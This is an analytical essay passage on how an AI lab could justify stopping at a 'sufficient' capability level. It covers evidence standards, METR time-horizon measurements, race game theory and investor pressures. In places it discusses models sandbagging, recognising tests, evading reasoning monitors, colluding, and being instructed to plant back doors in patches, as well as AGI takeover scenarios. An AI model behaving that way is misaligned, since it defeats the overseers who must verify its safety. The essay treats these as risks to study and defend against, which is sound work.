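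This argument depends heavily on the number of AGI owners. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching a successful takeover. The chance of at least one within ten years is about 5 percent with five owners and 63 percent with 100. If the cost of training an AGI falls as quickly as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, the number of owners may soon rise above five.

One reply is that the argument works only if attack is both easy and hard. If a single owner can defeat everyone by striking first, then the first AGI's owner could have stopped the others from building theirs. If that was too difficult, a later owner shouldn't be able to take over either. Herd answered that an attack could succeed and still be bloody and risky, so a responsible owner might delay until a less responsible one attacked. That seems right, but it makes the outcome depend on who is willing to act, and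 a later attacker would face rivals with AGIs of their own.

Other critics questioned whether attack has such an advantage outside biology. Some thought AI advisers would warn their owners against a war that everyone would lose, or that a large alliance could stay ahead of any single defector. The alliance is the most useful of these suggestions because it would give defenders more computing power than an attacker, but it would still have to detect an AGI running in secret.

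Herd wasn't persuaded that any of the replies solved the problem. He thought the world might survive for a while with a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hoped the first people to control one would see the danger, declare a worldwide ban on building more until further notice, and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the ban.

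## What evidence would justify declaring a level enough

Anyone who declares such a ban, or who only stops one lab's training runs, will have to explain why the AI they already have is enough. To support that claim with more than opinion, a lab needs separate evidence for each of the five premises, because strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

The lab has to say what would count as failing to meet its goal. A goal like "make the internet safer" is too vague to fail, so nobody could show that a model was enough for it. The best evidence for the level premise is that the model has already done a representative sample of the job's tasks, with the tools and supervision it would have in practice. A benchmark score helps only as far as the benchmark resembles the job.

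Safe use needs a different kind of evidence. One success proves that a model can do a task, so a lab can demonstrate that the model is useful. But no number of failures proves that a model can't do something harmful, so the lab has to argue that it is safe. A *safety case* is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system won't cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. To show conversion, the lab has to count finished results per month, and to show durability, it needs a dated forecast of what rivals will be able to do.

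### A worked case: the software hospitals run on

Suppose a lab claims that its model is capable enough to find and fix the serious flaws in 100 open-source programs that a country's hospitals depend on. The lab names the programs, defines a serious flaw as one that lets an outsider run their own code or read patients' records, and sets a deadline of 16 months. That is about how long the lab with a nine-month lead had before a rival reached four times its level. Most of the figures that follow are invented.

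The lab can't judge the model by counting the flaws it finds, because nobody knows how many the programs contain. Engineers could plant 200 flaws and see how many the model catches, but they can plant only the kinds they know about. The lab could also run the model on old versions of the programs and check whether it finds the flaws people discovered later, though its training data may describe those flaws.

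Two independent searches give a better estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the lab's model finds 800 serious flaws and another company's model finds 600, with 480 on both lists. The lab's model caught 480 of the other model's 600, or 80 percent. If it also caught 80 percent of all the flaws, the total is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 920, so about 80 remain. The lab would then keep searching, with new prompts and tools, until the estimated number remaining fell below ten. This method assumes that the searches are independent. If the two models share a blind spot, more flaws remain than the estimate suggests, and the lab can't tell this from the lists.

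The next step is converting discovered flaws into fixes. In Project Glasswing's first six weeks, maintainers patched 75 flaws, or roughly 50 a month. If the hospital programs' maintainers work at that speed and new code adds ten serious flaws a month, the backlog of 1,000 shrinks by 40 a month and takes 25 months to clear. The lab would then miss its deadline by nine months, even though its model was good enough at finding flaws. To meet the deadline, maintainers would have to fix about 73 flaws a month, and hospitals would still have to install the fixes.

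The safety case has to cover the possibility that the model adds a flaw of its own, since it would be rewriting software in every hospital. The lab could instruct a copy of the model to hide back doors in its patches, then count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 95 out of 100, a model that tried once would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. If the lab thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its model would try, the risk from this route is 0.1 percent. The 2 percent is the least reliable number because it depends on the model's intentions.

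The lab can test whether its patches hold up against stronger models without building one itself. Whenever another company releases one, the lab can use it to attack the patched code. If no other company builds one either, the patches don't have to withstand such an attack.

The lab should publish the results that would prove it wrong before it starts:

| Premise | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
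| Goal | Attackers keep shutting hospitals down through software that isn't on the list |
| Level | A model of similar ability finds more than ten serious flaws that the lab's model missed |
| Safe use | Reviewers miss more than 5 percent of the back doors |
| Conversion | Maintainers fix fewer than 73 flaws a month |
| Durability | A stronger model finds more than ten serious flaws in the patched code |

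Only a failure of level or durability would be a reason to want a stronger model. If maintainers are too slow, the lab should pay for more of them.

A contest between automated attackers and defenders would be better evidence than a count of flaws. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses one that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran until 2016. The defending programs had to protect a complex system on their own and respond within seconds. Narayanan wants such contests to run continually, so that people can see whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

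### METR's time horizons

Most goals are harder to sample than a list of programs, so a lab will be tempted to rely on a general measure of capability. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 3.6-month doubling time used in the earlier example of a lab with a nine-month lead. In March 2025, the longest time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

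A model that succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time could be too unreliable for the lab's goal and still too capable for its safeguards. If a project consists of ten such tasks and every one has to succeed, the model finishes the project about one time in a thousand. An attacker who makes ten attempts at such a task and needs only one success gets it 99.9 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent.

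Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Only 19 tasks took people longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

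Longer tasks are expensive to make, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra also wonders whether the concept still applies to projects that take months, because people usually split these into shorter pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of any size, though she thinks this probably won't fully work.

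The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so a lab that chose its stopping point by time horizon might stop four months too early or too late.

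A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon can be harder to achieve from a longer starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A bigger problem for most sufficiency claims is that these tasks have answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and may not extend to other work. METR has also begun to test judgement. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still,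 METR now rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A lab that wants to use its model for alignment research should care more about these results than about the 27-hour figure.

Performance at work may also be far below performance on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the horizons benchmarks imply at 80 percent success were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures roughly, from a general capability index, and some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratios are ten times too high, benchmarks would still overstate horizons at work by a factor of three or four.

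### Models that can do more than tests show

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is through *under-elicitation*, the failure to draw out everything the model can do. This happens when testers write poor prompts or give the model too few tools or too little time, or when the model holds back.

Suppose a goal needs AI at level 60, the safeguards work up to 62, and a model that is really at 65 scores only 55. The lab concludes that the model isn't useful enough and trains a stronger one, even though the current one is already capable enough. The lab also trusts safeguards that the current model could defeat.

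A successful demonstration avoids half of this problem. If the model has fixed the hospitals' software, whether it could have done more still matters for safety but not for the level premise.

When METR tested GPT-5, it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes using AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the results weren't misleading. This method relies on OpenAI being candid and on the written reasoning reflecting how the model works through the tasks.

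The second condition has become less secure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, found in November 2026 that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave outside it, but its good behaviour in the test becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is scheming, and that an honest model would always pass a certain test. The value of a pass depends on how often a scheming model would pass too:

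| How often a scheming model passes | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

If a scheming model would always recognise a test and behave well, the lab can't use that test to find out whether a model is scheming. Test awareness could also make a model seem more useful than it is, if the model works harder in tests than on ordinary tasks.

### What a lab can know about its rivals

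Forecasting rivals is harder still, because their best evidence is secret. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If a rival sped up by an amount in that range, a gap that once took nine months to close would take three to seven months. A lab judging its rivals from outside would probably face an even wider range.

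Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. A lab that had planned a two-year stop based on the August forecast would have had to reconsider within three months.

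Months may be the wrong unit for measuring a lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. If so, a lab with few chips could match a rival on benchmarks and still have much less time than it thinks.

### Safety cases as a basis for pacing

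Some people want to use safety cases to decide when a lab may continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that labs should slow capability development enough for risk prevention to keep up. His November proposals, which Lifland discusses, would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Outside testers would examine the model, evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also adopts safety cases, with one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

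Amodei's proposals are based on his view that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make it very low. If so, it makes sense to decide model by model, because a careful developer can continue and a careless one has to stop and fix the problem. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. A sufficiency argument needs that claim about today's systems.

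The AI Futures Project opposes relying on safety cases to decide when to slow AI development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a magic box that shows whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Even with the box, he argues, a lab could build a model too dangerous to deploy and then have it stolen. Waiting to stop until the box shows harm is also like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that says it will stop later, and a sudden stop might leave governments too little time to coordinate.

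Nobody has such a box. Westover thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and they could end up officially approving dangerous development. He also concedes that safety cases might hold a lab back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

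He would rather begin with rules that are easier to check, such as one barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they made it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Lifland estimates that Amodei's own proposal, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

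The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lifland supports the assessments, the outside testing and the government's power to block a model. He and Westover just don't want to wait for a model to fail before slowing down.

Westover's doubts about safety cases also apply to a lab that stops, because the safe-use premise is a safety case for the model it keeps. But they apply with less force, since the lab would have watched that model at work for months and could keep studying its faults. A lab that keeps scaling has to make a new safety case for each new model, with less experience of each one.

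### Whether a warning would come in time

A lab might reasonably keep scaling without proof of safety if it could count on a clear warning before disaster. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed in 2025 about whether it could. Narayanan expected dangers to appear gradually, as long as people measured the right things. If attackers began to gain on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improved, for example, he would take that as a sign that there was some level at which to slow down. Cotra thought such a level exists, but worried that companies would use AI mainly to build better AI, so that outsiders would see little until very capable systems suddenly appeared.

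Cotra asked Narayanan what should happen if a trial found that AI can already talk high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and said he would rather control the materials than pause AI. When Cotra asked what to do if the first test came too late for that, he accepted that some version of a pause could be warranted, provided open models weren't competitive with the frontier. Otherwise, a pause wouldn't keep the capability from attackers. That condition is now doubtful, because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on general benchmarks. If a test first finds the danger in the most advanced model, there might be only a few months to act.

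Narayanan also thinks safety shouldn't depend on models being unable to escape. He would prefer society to face weak versions of each problem and build up defences, because a barrier that has never failed may fail all at once. This counts against a plan to contain genius-level AI for a decade. Cotra replied that misaligned systems might cooperate with one another, in which case people couldn't rely on some AI systems to keep the rest in check.

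They did agree on transparency. Narayanan said his views would change substantially if he saw companies giving AI broad authority over internal work, such as leading teams and spending significant amounts of money. METR's study of Anthropic was a step towards that kind of disclosure, but the redactions kept much of its value from the public. Even when there is a warning, people can disagree about how to respond. Westover counts the attack on Hugging Face as part of the evidence that full speed is already unsafe, while the labs involved in the debate have mostly treated such incidents as reasons for better safeguards and a slower pace.

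### Which mistake is worse

Stopping too early delays the benefits of AI, while stopping too late could cause an irreversible catastrophe. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace considers the downsides of too much regulation minuscule compared with those of too little, and thinks humanity is unlikely to stop AI and not restart for an extremely long time. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy thinks that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

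A rough calculation shows where they differ. Let *q* be the chance that the next step causes a catastrophe and *w* the chance that a stop becomes permanent. Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1, a permanent stop as a loss of *v*, and an ordinary delay as a loss of *d*. Stopping is better if

*q* > *d* + *wv*.

Suppose *q* is 5 percent, *d* is 0.005, and never building superintelligence is as bad as the catastrophe, so *v* is 1. If *w* is 2 percent, the right-hand side is 0.025 and the lab should stop, but if *w* is 20 percent, it is 0.205 and the lab should build. Someone who thought a permanent stop unlikely could therefore accept wolajacy's values and still agree with Grace about what to do. And wolajacy expects computing to keep getting cheaper during a winter, which suggests a long delay more than a permanent one.

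The formula assumes that stopping prevents the catastrophe. If one lab stops but its rivals take the next step in capability anyway, *q* should include only the risk that the lab removes by stopping.

People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop rather than slow down a little. This puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. Narayanan puts it on whoever wants to restrict others, arguing that governments lose legitimacy when they limit people's freedom over speculative risks that nobody can quantify. Both can be right, since a lab may stop voluntarily on evidence that wouldn't justify a law.

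It seems sensible to require the most evidence for the decisions that are hardest to undo. A lab that stops at too low a level can usually resume, though it may have fallen behind its competitors. So it needs less evidence to declare its current model sufficient than it would need to declare the next one safe. But that doesn't lower the standard for using the current model. In the hospital case, the lab could stop training if it estimated that fewer than ten flaws remained, and reconsider if a rival's model found a hundred. It shouldn't let its own model rewrite the hospitals' software on such weak evidence.

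## Why competition makes stopping costly for a single lab

A lab can be right that its present AI is enough and still lose by stopping. Suppose two equally strong labs must each decide whether to train a more capable model. Present AI already offers most of what they want, so in this example, which uses invented numbers, the benefits total 90 if both stop and 100 if either continues. If both labs make the same choice, they split the benefits equally. If only one continues, most customers move to the better model, and that lab gets 90 while the other gets 10. A catastrophe would wipe out the benefits for both. Its chance is 20 percent if both continue, 15 percent if only one does, and zero if neither does.

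Multiplying a lab's share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives its expected payoff:

| A lab's choice | If the other stops | If the other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 45 | 8.5 |
| Continue | 76.5 | 40 |

Each lab does 31.5 better by continuing, whatever the other lab does. So both continue and expect 40 each, although each would get 45 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the real labs in July.

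A lab is tempted to continue because it can take a larger share of the benefits. Stronger AI adds only 10 to the total, and the added risk lowers the expected total by more than that. If a lab that continued alone took 52 of the 100 instead of 90, it would expect 44.2 and would rather stop if the other lab did. So even if a lab proved that the world needs nothing stronger, it would still have a reason to build stronger AI, because doing so could win the other lab's customers.

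### How bad a catastrophe has to be

So far, a catastrophe costs a lab only its share of the benefits. Suppose the lab also counts a further loss *D*, because its owners and staff care about their own lives and other people's. If the other lab stops, this one prefers to stop when

45 > 76.5 − 0.15*D*, or *D* > 210.

If the other lab continues, it prefers to stop when

8.5 − 0.15*D* > 40 − 0.2*D*, or *D* > 630.

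When *D* is below 210, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. When it is above 630, each lab stops whatever the other does. In between, each lab wants to do what the other does, so it should stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is greater than 315/*D* − 0.5. That chance has to be above 55 percent when *D* is 300, but only above 13 percent when *D* is 500.

The second threshold exists only because the total risk falls from 20 percent to 15 percent when one lab stops. If one lab continuing posed as much risk as two, *D* would cancel out of the comparison, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a lab stop alone.

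| Chance of catastrophe if one lab continues | *D* above which a lab stops if the other does | *D* above which it stops regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 285 | 390 |
| 15% | 210 | 630 |
| 19% | 147 | 3,190 |
| 20% | 135 | No such value |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a race between two equal players who would both suffer the catastrophe.

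This may help explain why people who fear extinction keep building AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. A *D* of 630 means valuing human survival at roughly six times the benefits of AI, and most people would value it at far more than that. But someone can value survival that highly and still build AI if they think that stopping their own lab would barely change the risk.

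### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

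A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's ability, the calculation is short. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability *s* too. The cost of the cut is ε/*n*, since the team wins one time in *n* anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. The gain and the cost balance at

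*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because cutting corners matters less when ability mostly decides the winner.

With μ at 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in ability. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
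|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because teams can tell when reducing safety will help them win. A team that knows only its own ability takes more risks if that ability is low. When all abilities are public, the leader reduces safety just enough that the runner-up has no reason to compete. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead in ability chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

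Adding teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own ability and μ is 5, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Stopping isn't an option in this model, because some team always builds the AI. The model's enmity parameter, *e*, is still relevant to sufficiency. A lab that thought a rival's success would serve its goals nearly as well as its own would have an *e* close to zero and would take full precautions. In practice, labs and governments that agree on how much AI is enough may still disagree about who should have it.

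The teams would also be better off if they could all agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of ability, that payoff is 0.25 in the race and 0.5 if both take full precautions.

### What changes when labs can respond

Real labs make choices repeatedly during a race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers sell products along the way and customers may abandon a developer caught being unsafe. Suppose one developer cuts corners to go twice as fast as a safe rival and so takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If its chance of getting caught in a given round is above one in four, it does worse in that round, on average, than if it had been safe. Cutting corners might still be worth it for the final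 prize, especially in a short race with few rounds in which to lose customers.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

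With a constant hazard whenever capability is ahead of safety, the results depend on two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety research. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing alone. If *g* is one half, α is 20 percent a year and β is 10 percent, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. When the hazard is below 5 percent, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 percent, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 10 percent, pacing can last but a race at full speed can't.

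These firms care only about profit, so their *D* is zero. That would guarantee a race in the two-lab game, but in this model the threat of a later race can keep both firms slow now. The model also includes the condition behind the second threshold: a leader that slows down lowers the risk until its rival catches up, but a firm that is level with a racing rival can't lower it by stopping.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest model for several months, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. The 2013 result seems to point the other way because it concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, which can tempt a team to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up.

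The same reasoning can apply to governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. In this model, self-interest can favour a moratorium if the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of winning. None of these models shows which situation real labs are in, because nobody has measured the hazard or the profits well enough.

### If one lab stops, another leads

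Labs usually defend continuing by arguing that a lab that stops only gives its place to someone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* grants that slowing AI development would probably be good if people could do it effectively, but argues that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. It adds that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The legal publication Lawfare agrees that a single lab's pause would accomplish little.

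Many people inside the labs describe their position the same way. 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask their own employers to stop first.

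The two-lab game shows why fear of catastrophe needn't weaken this argument. Suppose a careful lab thinks its rival is so reckless that the risk of catastrophe would be 22 percent if the rival continued alone and 20 percent if both continued. Stopping is then worth 7.8 − 0.22*D* and continuing is worth 40 − 0.2*D*, so the case for continuing gets stronger as the severity of the catastrophe, *D*, increases. The 2025 paper on preemption calls a version of this the "Saviour's Trap".

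Under this argument, the lab also aims to influence how everyone builds AI. Amodei calls his strategy for this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt and analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. It also uses responsible practices to attract staff. When recruits say they came because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

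Amodei thinks a company can best influence the industry's habits when it is in front. If so, how capable a lab's AI must be to keep that influence depends on how capable its rivals' AI is, because a lab that a rival overtakes may have less say. A lab could therefore accept that its AI is sufficient for medicine and even for alignment research, but continue in order to stay influential.

### Replies to the replacement argument

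A lab that stopped should keep some of that influence. Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead, Anthropic induces others to race there too, and that the safety standards it spreads are still "woefully inadequate". The evidence from recruiting shows that companies copy one another's practices, but not that the copied practices reduce danger more than the extra competition increases it.

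A stop also slows imitators, though not by much if they can learn from other leading labs. If slowing them lowered the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 12 percent when only the rival continues, the value of *D* at which a lab should stop regardless would fall from 630 to 390.

Another reply is that giving up billions of dollars in sales is better evidence that a lab believes AI is dangerous than anything its executives could say. Other labs might follow, and governments might take the danger more seriously. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April 2026 is a partial precedent. According to Axios, the disclosure of what the model could do jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. But that danger was specific, and outsiders could check the software flaws. A lab that stopped because of a vaguer worry might appear to be advertising or to have run out of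 ideas. If it then resumed with little to show for the pause, people would have less reason to believe it the next time.

The signal also works only if the rival cares enough to stop too. In the two-lab game, a rival with a *D* of 300 prefers to stop once it is sure the other lab has stopped, but a rival with a *D* of 100 prefers to continue, because continuing alone is worth 61.5 to it and stopping is worth 45.

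Every competitor can use the replacement argument at once. If five labs each continue because each believes it is the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. A lab can also repeat the argument at every level of capability, however dangerous, as long as another lab is still building. These problems don't refute the argument, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player can be right about its own choice while all of them end up worse off. But a lab that relies on the argument should want a way for everyone to stop together.

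Anthropic accepts this, and expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. When the company dropped an earlier commitment, Kaplan said he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Conditional offers like Anthropic's are easy to make, and a lab with a low *D* could make one and then cheat, so the offer depends heavily on verification.

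### Investors, staff and the stock market

Competition puts pressure on a lab partly through its investors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its initial public offering to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra already accounted for about 13 percent of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with 8 percent for Claude Fable, and some potential investors were re-evaluating Anthropic's position.

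Other investors weren't worried, because large companies take a long time to change suppliers. If these investors are right, the 90-to-10 split in the two-lab game is too extreme. With a 60-to-40 split, the payoff advantage of continuing falls from 31.5 to 6, and the two thresholds for *D* fall from 210 and 630 to 40 and 120. So a lab whose customers are slow to switch gives up less by stopping, at least for a while.

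Anthropic's growth makes stopping look more expensive. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In the model of two firms that watch each other, both cutoffs rise in proportion to how much capability affects profits. If those effects were ten times as large as in the earlier example, the cutoffs would be 50 and 100 percent a year, and firms that cared only about profit would keep racing even at very high levels of danger.

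A lab that has promised to spend a great deal also needs its revenue to keep growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, nearly 14 years of revenue at the July rate. The commitment doesn't force Anthropic to train stronger models, because it could use the data centres to run its current models for more customers. But it would have trouble paying if a rival's better model drew those customers away.

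Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow the company's progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue. Before the IPO, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch for the same risk.

Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to keep developing more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public-benefit purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares if the company stops, which would make it harder to raise money and would lower the value of employees' shares.

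Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent after Amodei announced on 30 November that the next training run would start at least six weeks late. This is weak evidence that investors would accept a stop, because they could still expect a stronger model within months, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But the rise does count against the idea that markets punish every delay.

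Some investors might even gain from a joint stop. Someone who owned equal parts of both labs in the game would expect 90 in total if both stopped, 85 if one did and 80 if neither did. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI, so many people with diversified savings are partly in this position. But they also own chipmakers and power companies that profit from the race, and a joint stop raises antitrust questions. OpenAI doesn't yet face pressure from public shareholders, though its private investors also want returns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that concerns about AI safety made 2026 a bad time to go public.

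Staff can push a lab to stop or to continue. Nolan reports that on the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A lab that stopped for good would have to find such work for nearly all its model builders. Those who preferred to train stronger models could join a competitor and take their knowledge with them.

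## How "enough" fared in the nuclear arms race

American officials argued several times during the nuclear arms race about how much was enough, and many of their once-secret papers are now public. They faced a version of the two-lab problem because they expected the Soviet Union to build whatever it could. The first argument began in September 1949, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US weapons programme, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super".

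An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off fusion in a form of hydrogen, and designers can make the bomb more powerful by adding more of this cheap fuel. In 1949 nobody knew how to start the fusion.

### The case against the hydrogen bomb

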